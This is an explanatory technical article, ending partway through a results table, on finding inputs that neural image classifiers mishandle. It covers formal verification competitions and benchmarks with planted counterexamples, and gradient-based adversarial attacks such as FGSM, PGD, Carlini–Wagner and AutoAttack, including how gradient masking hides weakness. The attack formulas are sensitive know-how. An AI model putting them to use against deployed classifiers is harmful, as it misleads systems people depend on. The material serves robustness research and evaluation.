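# Finding the inputs and data points a neural network handles badly: counterexamples, model criticism and adversarial examples

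## What counts as an anomaly in a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many parameters, which a training procedure adjusts using examples so that the network can do tasks such as labelling photographs or filtering spam. An anomaly is an input that the network mislabels, a kind of input on which it errs far more often than on others, or an item in the training data that causes errors on other inputs. Engineers usually report how often a network is right as a single percentage, which doesn't identify these particular failures. Researchers look for them to decide whether a network is fit for use, and often to change the training data and train again.

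### Average loss and average accuracy

The simplest case is a classifier, a network that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Its training data are n pairs, each consisting of an input (the pixel values of a photograph, say) and the correct label. A loss function turns the network's answer on a pair into a number, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Write θ for all the parameters together and loss_i(θ) for the loss on pair i. Training looks for the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

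$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}_i(\theta)$$

In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain a network through its training data, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) call this quantity the empirical risk. They distinguish the parameters that minimise it from the estimate that training produces. For neural networks the two can differ, because training adjusts θ in small steps that reduce the loss and may stop before the loss reaches its lowest point.

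A low training loss is weak evidence that a network will handle new inputs well. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It made no errors on the training digits but misclassified 1.64% of new ones. Practitioners therefore keep some labelled data, called held-out data, out of training. They commonly use one part of it to choose between candidate networks and reserve another part, the test data, for the final measurement.

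Test accuracy is an average too, and a small group of inputs barely moves it. Suppose a network is 99.5% accurate on 99% of inputs and 50% accurate on the other 1%. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.99 \times 0.995 + 0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.99005$$

or 99.0%. In a test set of 10,000 inputs, 100 belong to the weak group and the network gets about 50 of them wrong, which is as many errors as it makes on the other 9,900 together. Bringing the weak group up to 99.5% would add only half a percentage point to the overall figure. A different network that is 99.0% accurate on every kind of input would get the same score, and nobody could tell the two apart from the score alone.

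Deliberate attacks raise the same difficulty. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, plots the accuracy of two hypothetical classifiers against the size of an attacker's changes to the inputs. One classifier is more accurate on unchanged inputs but loses accuracy faster as the changes grow, so a designer who compares only accuracy on unchanged inputs may pick the more fragile one.

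### Inputs, slices and training points

A single input is an anomaly, or counterexample, when the network's output on it breaks a stated requirement, usually the requirement to give the right label. Some counterexamples occur in ordinary data. Others are adversarial examples, which someone makes by changing an input within stated limits until the network errs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as small but intentionally worst-case, and the resulting wrong answers as confident.

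A slice is a group of inputs that share a feature, on which a tester can measure accuracy separately. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), which tested networks that detect cars, gives the example of white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads. A failure on a slice is a high error rate, so one missed car does not establish it, and the network may still detect many other cars in the slice. The tester needs enough inputs to estimate that rate. With 100 inputs and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The tester also has to find the right combination of features, which is hard because the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of features.

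A training point can cause errors on other inputs even when the network has fitted the point and reproduces its label. Poché and colleagues call the training samples with the highest impact on the fitted model "influential instances", and picture such a sample as bending the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with different labels. Influence is not always harmful, but it becomes so when, for instance, the label is wrong or an attacker planted the point. Biggio and Roli use "poisoning" for an attack through the training data and "evasion" for an attack through the inputs of a finished network.

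Being handled badly by a network is different from being unusual. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06, which left the digits looking almost the same, reduced accuracy to 0%. The search continued until the network erred, so the 0% was guaranteed, but it is surprising that such a small change was enough. One of their networks made no errors under random noise of 0.1, even though smaller adversarial changes made it fail every time.

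The network's behaviour also determines whether a slice or training point is an anomaly, although oddity is a reason to look at one. The weak group in the arithmetic above is an anomaly because accuracy on it is 50%, not because it makes up 1% of inputs, and a network could handle an equally rare group without trouble. An odd but correctly labelled training photograph may be the network's only example of some rare situation, while an ordinary photograph with the wrong label can make the network perform worse.

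### How a searcher knows that an output is wrong

Any search for failures needs a way to tell which outputs are wrong. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) starts from an ideal one, a human "decision oracle" that gives the right answer for any input. The network errs wherever its top label differs from the oracle's. People can't check every candidate in a large automated search, so researchers mostly rely on substitutes for the oracle.

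The most common substitute is a held-out label, a human judgement recorded in advance. Labels cover only the inputs that people collected, and they can be wrong. Huang and colleagues set labelling errors aside as part of the error that no classifier could avoid. That is reasonable in a survey of methods, but less so for someone reviewing individual failures, because when the label is wrong, a correct answer looks exactly like a failure.

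Another substitute is a change too small to alter the label. The searcher slightly alters a correctly labelled input, for example by moving every pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and assumes that the old label still holds. The permitted changes make up the perturbation set. If a photograph of a red traffic light becomes a "green light" after such a change, the network is wrong, and no person needs to look at the altered picture. Huang and colleagues state that the small distance stands in for the human oracle. The assumption becomes less reliable as the permitted changes grow, and it can't be used for inputs far from any labelled one.

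A renderer, a program that draws pictures from numerical settings, is another source of correct answers. Dreossi and colleagues wrote one that pastes one to three cars onto a road background, so the right answer is known from the positions it used. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a testing toolkit built on such a program, shows a picture of two cars in which the network reported only one. The tester still has to decide how bad an answer must be to count as a failure. Dreossi and colleagues compared the network's boxes with the true ones and counted a precision or recall below 0.75 as a failure. Precision is the share of reported cars that are really there, and recall is the share of real cars that the network reports. A network may also fail on a picture because of how the program drew it, yet handle the same scene correctly on a real road.

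The remaining sources of truth are formal properties and human judges. A formal property is a requirement precise enough for a program to check, such as "every input in this region gets the same label". A verification program can sometimes prove that no counterexample to such a property exists, which no other source of truth allows. Human judges can assess what nobody has managed to write down as a formula, but they are slow and sometimes disagree with each other.

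It is possible to know that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. If two nearly identical pictures get different labels, the network has broken the property just quoted, but the property does not determine which label is correct. Jha and Seshia (2015) make the general point in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that checking a candidate against a specification may yield a counterexample without a label, and that getting the label can take a separate query. Training on the counterexample requires that label.

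### Where the three families of methods come from

Counterexample search has its roots in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) presented a language in which a programmer writes a program with holes in it and a specification of what the finished program must do. A synthesizer fills the holes and a verifier checks the result. If the check fails, the verifier returns an input on which the program goes wrong, and the synthesizer's next program must handle that input correctly. The method became known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS.

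*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) illustrates the loop with the toy problem of finding a constant C such that x × C equals x + x for every x. Suppose the synthesizer starts with the single input x = 0. Any constant works for that input, so it might propose C = 5. The verifier finds that x = 1 gives 5 instead of 2 and returns that input to the synthesizer. Only C = 2 works for both inputs. A few well-chosen inputs are often enough to determine the whole answer. On one sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the synthesizer determined more than 1,024 integer constants after analysing 600 candidates.

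Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the 2006 paper, also worked on the car-detection study by Dreossi and colleagues, which applies the same loop to a network instead of a program. They generate images that the network gets wrong, add them to the training set and train again. The synthesizer's next program is certain to handle every counterexample found so far, whereas retraining only lowers the average error, so the new network may still fail on the added images. Jha and Seshia list this among the differences between the fields, noting that formal synthesis requires a program that meets its specification exactly, while machine learning usually has no formal specification and allows some errors.

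Model criticism began in statistics. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, described scientific learning as a repeated alternation of estimation and criticism, and divided a statistical model accordingly. In symbols, the joint probability of data y and parameters θ factors as

$$p(y, \theta) = p(\theta \mid y)\, p(y)$$

The posterior, p(θ | y), ranks parameter values assuming the model is right, and it can do this just as smoothly when the model is badly wrong. For this reason, Box (1982) argued in *Ecumenism in Statistics* that Bayesian inference solves estimation but cannot supply the most essential part of criticism. For that part, the statistician uses the predictive distribution, p(y), to check whether data like those observed would be surprising if the model were true.

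In a later version of the check, the statistician simulates new datasets from the fitted model and looks for ways in which the real one differs. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) treats this procedure as a key part of data analysis. In *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) object that it uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to check it, and they check against held-out data instead. A network needs a test set for much the same reason. An ordinary image classifier assigns probabilities only to labels, so nobody can simulate photographs from it and run Box's check unchanged. We can still ask where, and in what respect, the model fails to describe the data. One method derived from the check picks out criticisms, which are data points that a set of typical examples represents poorly.

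Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in 2013, when they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They report that for every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see. Many of the altered images also misled networks that had a different design or were trained on entirely different images, so the fault could not be specific to one training run.

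Biggio and Roli object to dating the whole field from the work of Szegedy and colleagues. By their account, Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, had shown from 2004 on that a few careful changes of wording would get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues had also used gradients, the directions in which a classifier's output changes fastest, to construct such evasions systematically in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). Biggio and Roli's objection seems fair. Szegedy and colleagues added the demonstration that changes people can hardly see will fool deep image networks.

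### Training data as weights in the loss

Whatever method turns up a failure, the developer who wants to repair it through the training data has one formula to work with. It is the training loss from above, with a weight w_i on each point:

$$L_w(\theta) = \sum_{i} w_i \, \text{loss}_i(\theta)$$

Ordinary training sets every weight w_i to 1/n. Removing a point sets its weight to zero, and adding a new one raises its weight from zero. A weight can also be changed without adding or removing the point. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the best θ.

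If a training set has 10,000 points and the weak group from the earlier example has 100 of them, the group carries 1% of the total weight. Counting each member ten times raises the group's weight to 1,000 against 9,900 for the rest, a share of about 9%. Adding 900 fresh examples of the same kind at normal weight produces the same share, but it also gives the network new information, whereas the tenfold weight only repeats what was already there. In hard-negative mining, an older practice in computer vision that Szegedy and colleagues compare with their own proposal, developers find the training examples that the model gets badly wrong and train again with more emphasis on those. Adversarial training, which uses examples generated against the current state of the network, also fits the formula, but the added inputs depend on θ, so the sum changes as training goes on.

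The formula also shows a limit to what weights can do. They determine the trade-off when lowering the loss on some points raises it on others. If some θ brings every loss to zero, it minimises the weighted sum under any choice of non-negative weights. Large networks can come close to this on their training data. Several parameter settings may then fit the training points equally well but err on different new inputs, and the weights alone give no reason to prefer one.

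## Counterexamples found or ruled out by a solver

Trying more inputs can reveal more counterexamples, but it can't show that none are left. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of mathematical constraints, can sometimes show that a region of inputs contains no counterexamples. The tester gives it the network, the region and a requirement on the output, and asks whether any input in the region breaks the requirement.

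Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, state the question in a general form. For a region C and a function h that is positive exactly where the requirement holds, the solver has to decide whether

$$h(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in C$$

Often the requirement is that small changes to a correctly labelled input x₀ must not change its label y. C then contains every input that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate, and h is the lead of the correct label over its closest rival:

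$$h(x) = \min_{i \neq y}\,\bigl(f_y(x) - f_i(x)\bigr)$$

Here f_i(x) is the network's score for label i. Any x in C with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample.

### Linear pieces, bounds and splits

Each unit in a network takes a weighted sum u of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function, most commonly relu(u), which equals u when u is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Both cases are linear, so once the solver has fixed a case for every unit, the whole network is a linear function on the part of the region where those cases apply. Finding the lowest value of h there is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly.

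The number of combinations makes this difficult. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of small networks called ACAS Xu, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units with two cases each, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No input can produce most of these combinations, but the solver still needs a way to rule them out.

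It does this with bounds. Take the function

$$f(x) = \text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2$$

and the claim that f is at most 1.5. On this region relu(x) lies between 0 and 2, and relu(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so f lies between −1 and 2. Passing intervals through the network like this is the simplest form of bound propagation. It leaves the claim undecided, because the upper bound of 2 is too high for a proof and yet gives no input on which f exceeds 1.5. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent. To reach 2, x would have to be 2 in one term and at most 1 in the other.

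Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the region and bounding each part separately. The natural place to split is x = 1, where relu(x − 1) switches from one case to the other. Below 1 that term is 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1. Above 1 both units pass their input through, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. So f is at most 1 on the whole region, which also settles the claim about 1.5. The solver needs the linear formulas for this, because plain intervals on the part from 1 to 2 would again give an upper bound of 2.

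The claim that f is at most 0.8 is false, and one input is enough to show it: f(0.9) = 0.9.

Modern tools replace an undecided unit with straight lines above and below it, which gives tighter bounds than intervals. Since relu(x − 1) is never less than x − 1, f is at most x − (x − 1) = 1, and no split is necessary. But relu(x − 1) is also never less than 0, and using that line instead gives only f ≤ x, hence a bound of 2. A line with slope α between 0 and 1 gives a bound of 2 − α. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, tightens its bounds by gradient ascent. In a deep network, even the best lines usually leave the bounds somewhat loose, so the solver also has to split, turning one problem into two each time.

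A run can end in three ways. The solver finds a counterexample, proves that there is none by using bounds to rule one out in every part of the region, or runs out of time before doing either. Many tools begin with a gradient attack, which searches quickly for a counterexample but proves nothing if it fails.

### Why some questions take too long

In the 2017 paper *Reluplex*, which Huang and colleagues cite, Katz and colleagues introduced a solver for ReLU networks and proved that deciding whether some input meets given linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Anyone who has such an input can check it quickly, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

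The proof shows that networks can encode logic puzzles such as 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses like "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, the unit relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 otherwise. To rule out fractional inputs, one can add an output relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A solver that finds an input for which all these outputs are 0 has solved the puzzle. One benchmark in the 2025 competition consists of 100 random puzzles turned into networks in a similar way, half of them solvable, so the organisers knew every answer in advance.

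NP-completeness concerns the worst case and doesn't predict how long a solver will take on a particular network. Kaulen and colleagues recall that the original ACAS Xu questions took seconds to days to answer, and that some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools answered all 186 of them within a limit of 116 seconds each.

### What the competitions measured

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark usually add up to no more than six hours. In 2025, seven tools ran on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The tasks included image classification, malware detection, aircraft maintenance and power-grid control. The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGGNet16, an image classifier from 2014.

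On the regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%. It settled all 1,080 instances from one benchmark, safeNLP, which uses two networks of about 4,000 parameters each. Without safeNLP, its share is 92%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, it settled 64.5%.

A network's parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about VGGNet16, some of which let only a single pixel vary. It settled 125 of 200 questions about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, where every pixel could move by 1/255. The team that proposed the transformer benchmark had first removed most of the images that an attack could break or simple bounds could verify. The teams also voted on which benchmarks belonged in the regular track. Because the questions were selected in these ways, I would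 not read the solve rates as the chance of getting an answer about a new network.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks and 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 instances (94%), though the set had changed too much to compare this result with the previous year's. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

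SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs a gradient attack and then computes linear bounds, without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. On these benchmarks, at least, simple methods found most of the known counterexamples, and more complex methods were useful mainly for proving that none existed.

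Timeouts can also leave open which of two networks is more robust. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. He allowed 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 verification problems, and 2,994 timed out. The solver proved one CIFAR-10 network robust on 66.04% of test images and timed out on 6.58%, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version, it proved robustness on 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%, giving a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. The wider network could therefore be more robust, even though it has fewer proofs.

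### When the tools disagree

A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. When a tool reports that none exists, it usually gives the organisers no proof that another program could check. For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can detect a false report only if another tool finds a counterexample. To discourage guessing, the rules award 10 points for a correct verdict and deduct 150 for an incorrect one.

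Verification tools can report false proofs. Zhou and colleagues recall that in 2023 the team behind the tool Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later traced these results to a problem in how the tool used an external solver. No participant had found a counterexample in that benchmark, so comparing participants' verdicts could not have exposed the mistake.

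Rounding makes disagreements harder to settle. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that a network could give different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware, breaking the requirement on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once with exact replay and once with a tolerance of one millionth when checking whether the output broke the requirement. The table gives the counts for the regular track. "Incorrect" includes cases where a solver claimed a counterexample but didn't provide a valid one.

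| Tool | Settled (exact replay) | Incorrect (exact replay) | Incorrect (with tolerance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs from samples and local optimisation, and its developer acknowledges that its "proofs" are unsound. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 instances, but α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must have been false. NNV still got the highest score on the benchmark under exact replay, whereas scoring with a tolerance penalised 19 of its verdicts and reduced its score to zero. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

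Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench, a benchmark with planted counterexamples, to catch false proofs without relying on a second tool. For half of the inputs in a synthetic dataset, they choose a random change within the permitted limit and a random wrong label. They then train a network using a loss with two parts. One part trains the network to give the wrong label at the planted point, but only by a small margin, because a large margin would make the point easy to find. The other part is adversarial training, which makes the network resist attacks everywhere else. These aims conflict, so the training reuses attacks from several recent rounds to keep the network resistant to earlier ones. Finally, they discard any planted point that failed to become a counterexample and any instance that a stronger attack can break.

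The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, which exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Some of the people who built it also develop α,β-CROWN.

The 2025 competition included a version of the benchmark with 50 instances, all of which had counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported false proofs for 12, while CORA found none and reported false proofs for 18. α,β-CROWN's perfect score is weaker evidence than the other tools' errors because its team had proposed the benchmark. The two tools' 30 false proofs also earned points under exact replay, even though the answers were known. Kaulen and colleagues say they will explore using known answers as the reference in later editions.

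For 2026 the organisers required the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within the region. If its output broke the requirement only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool that found it still got its points, but the result no longer counted against a tool that had reported a proof. This avoids penalising a correct proof because of rounding, but a false proof can also escape a penalty if the only counterexamples anyone finds are borderline.

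### Using counterexamples to repair the network

Counterexample-guided repair applies the program synthesis loop described earlier to a network's parameters θ. The ideal repair keeps the training loss L as low as possible while meeting the requirement on the whole region:

$$\min_{\theta} L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_\theta(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } x \in C$$

(The constraint uses ≥ because a minimum may not exist with a strict inequality. A developer who wants a strict lead can require a small positive margin.) A region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can list all the constraints. The repair loop therefore starts with no constraints, and a verifier searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the developer adds the constraint for that input and refits θ, and the verifier checks the new network. If it finds none, the loop ends with a proof for the whole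 region.

The loop must end when a synthesizer chooses among finitely many programs, because each counterexample eliminates at least the current one, but it may never end when the parameters can take any real value. Suppose the requirement is θ − x ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1, the loss favours small θ, and θ starts at 0. If the verifier returns x = 1/2, refitting gives θ = 1/2. The verifier may then return 3/4, then 7/8, and so on, so that θ approaches 1 without ever reaching it. If the verifier instead returned the worst violation, x = 1, the loop would end after one refit.

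Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, treat the loop as an algorithm for robust optimisation, which deals with constraints that must hold for every value in a set. They prove that the loop terminates for some models more restricted than neural networks and disprove termination in a general setting, but leave the question open for neural networks. In their experiments, common verifiers and falsifiers (tools that only search for counterexamples) worked well for repair despite an unfavourable theoretical result, so it is reasonable for a developer to try the loop even though it hasn't been proven to finish.

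### What a proof leaves out

A sound proof covers every input in the region. But it usually applies to an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. If the correct label's score leads by only a ten-millionth, rounding could put another label ahead. Some tools account for this, including PyRAT, whose developers say that its calculations on ordinary processors remain valid under floating-point rounding.

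The region may also cover a much smaller range of conditions than the network will meet in use. In the MetaRoom benchmark, which tests indoor object recognition under camera movement, a typical region allows the camera to shift by a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of the benchmark's 100 instances in 2025 and found counterexamples in 5, but a proof at that scale provides no guarantee for a robot that moves its camera by a centimetre. For text, the region can be hard to interpret. The safeNLP benchmark turns a sentence and several rewordings into embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent inputs, and takes the smallest box containing them as the region. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that may not correspond to any sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside the box.

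Finally, the solver checks only the requirements that someone has written down. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" passes any test of whether small changes to a cat photograph alter its label. The ACAS Xu benchmark has ten properties, but it checks only four of them on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network. A network can satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them describes.

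## Adversarial perturbations found by optimisation

A solver seeking a proof must account for every input in a region, and on large networks it usually succeeds only when the region is tiny. An attack searches the region for a single input that the network gets wrong. It uses optimisation to change the input within the permitted limits so that the loss rises as much as possible. This is practical for very large networks because backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which is how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes.

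### Small changes that add up

The arithmetic is simplest for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε shifts the score furthest by moving every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The shift is

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If the mean absolute weight is 0.02 and ε is 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × 784 × 0.02 = 1.57. If the score is the log-odds of the correct label and the classifier gives that label a probability of 80%, the score is 1.39. The attack lowers it to −0.18, a probability of 45%, so the classifier picks the other label.

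Random changes of the same size shift the output much less. If every weight is 0.02 in absolute value and each pixel moves by 0.1 up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is 0.1 × 0.02 × √784 = 0.056, which is 28 times smaller than the shift from the attack. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so an attacker's advantage over chance is greater on larger images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, and 99% of attacked digits wrong when every pixel could move by 0.25.

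### From one gradient step to many

For a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

This is the best change if the loss is linear over the whole perturbation set. In a deep network the gradient may change over a short distance, so a single large step can miss a counterexample within the limits.

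Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Bigl(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The projection Π moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest limit. The method increases the loss, so "ascent" would be a better name than "descent". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the method from a random point in the perturbation set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255 in total and up to 2/255 per step.

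In their tests, the measured robustness of one CIFAR-10 network depended on the attack. The network, which they had adversarially trained, labelled 87.3% of unchanged images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. Networks they trained instead on one-step examples with a large ε learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD.

A search that climbs a gradient can stop at a local maximum, a point from which no small step raises the loss even though a higher loss exists elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of their two datasets and ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for a given image and network were similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD.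 The conjecture held fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, since a stronger set of attacks in 2020 lowered its accuracy only to 44.0%, but it held much less well for some other people's defences.

### The Carlini–Wagner objective

An attacker can also ask for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built three attacks on this question, one for each common way of measuring a change: the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any one pixel. The general objective is

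$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| + c\, g(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

where g is at most 0 exactly when the network gives the label t. One suitable choice uses the logits z, the network's scores before it converts them into probabilities:

$$g(x') = \max\Bigl(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; 0\Bigr)$$

While another label leads, g is positive and its gradient steers the optimiser towards the target label. Once the target leads, g is 0 and the optimiser can only improve the objective by shrinking the change. The constant c sets the weight of g relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the optimiser does best by leaving the image unchanged. If it is too large, the attack works but changes the image more than necessary, so the attacker tries several values.

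Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, describes how Carlini and Wagner ensure this without a separate constraint. They optimise a new variable w and set δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) − x. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the altered pixel x + δ always lies between 0 and 1.

The changes can be extremely small. Carlini and Wagner made the Inception v3 network mislabel images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

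### Gradient masking

An attack may fail because the perturbation set contains no counterexample, or because the gradient doesn't point the search towards one. The second case is called gradient masking, and it makes a network look more robust than it is.

Rescaling the logits is enough to cause it. With two labels, the gradient of the usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is

$$(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x (z_{\text{other}} - z_y)$$

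where p_y is the probability of the correct label. If the correct label leads by 5, then 1 − p_y is about 0.007, which is small but usable, since the attack takes only the sign. Now multiply every logit by 10. The network gives every input the same label as before, so exactly the same counterexamples exist. But the lead is now 50 and 1 − p_y is about 2 × 10⁻²². A computer working at ordinary precision rounds p_y to 1 and the gradient to zero, and PGD stays where it started.

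Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, worked largely in this way. The developer trains one network with its logits divided by a constant, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities. This reduced the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that distillation had enlarged the logits. They scaled the logits back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and produced their chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their later attacks, which use the objective above, succeeded on every image they tried.

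Randomness and extra processing steps can also hide the gradient. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness evaluation, Talluri (2026) gives the example of diffusion purification, in which a generative model cleans up each image before the classifier labels it. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests had computed the gradient through the cleaning step incorrectly, and that most of the apparent robustness disappeared once they corrected it. Talluri's summaries need checking against the originals, though. Talluri writes that AutoAttack, the standard test described next, showed that robustness had been overestimated by more than 10 points "in most cases", but the original paper reports 13 such cases among 49 networks.

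Some reported accuracies under attack are impossibly high. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that claimed 70% accuracy when every pixel could move by 0.7 of its range. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey, and a classifier must give all those identical images the same label. With ten equally common categories, it would be right 10% of the time, so an attack that leaves accuracy at 70% has failed to find this perturbation.

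### AutoAttack

To stop each research group from testing its defence with an attack it had tuned itself, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints the program halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far.
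- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, once for each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also for nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and may query the network 5,000 times.

The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, is designed to resist the rescaling problem. In its simpler, untargeted form it is

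$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i \;-\; z_y}{z_{\text{1st}} \;-\; z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

where the bottom of the fraction is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss and its gradient stay the same size relative to the decision.

A network's robust accuracy is the percentage of test images it still classifies correctly under all four attacks. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly by four CIFAR-10 defences, which Croce and Hein tested with changes of at most about 8/255 per pixel. The four are the network from Mądry and colleagues and defences by Atzmon and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues.

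| Defence | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
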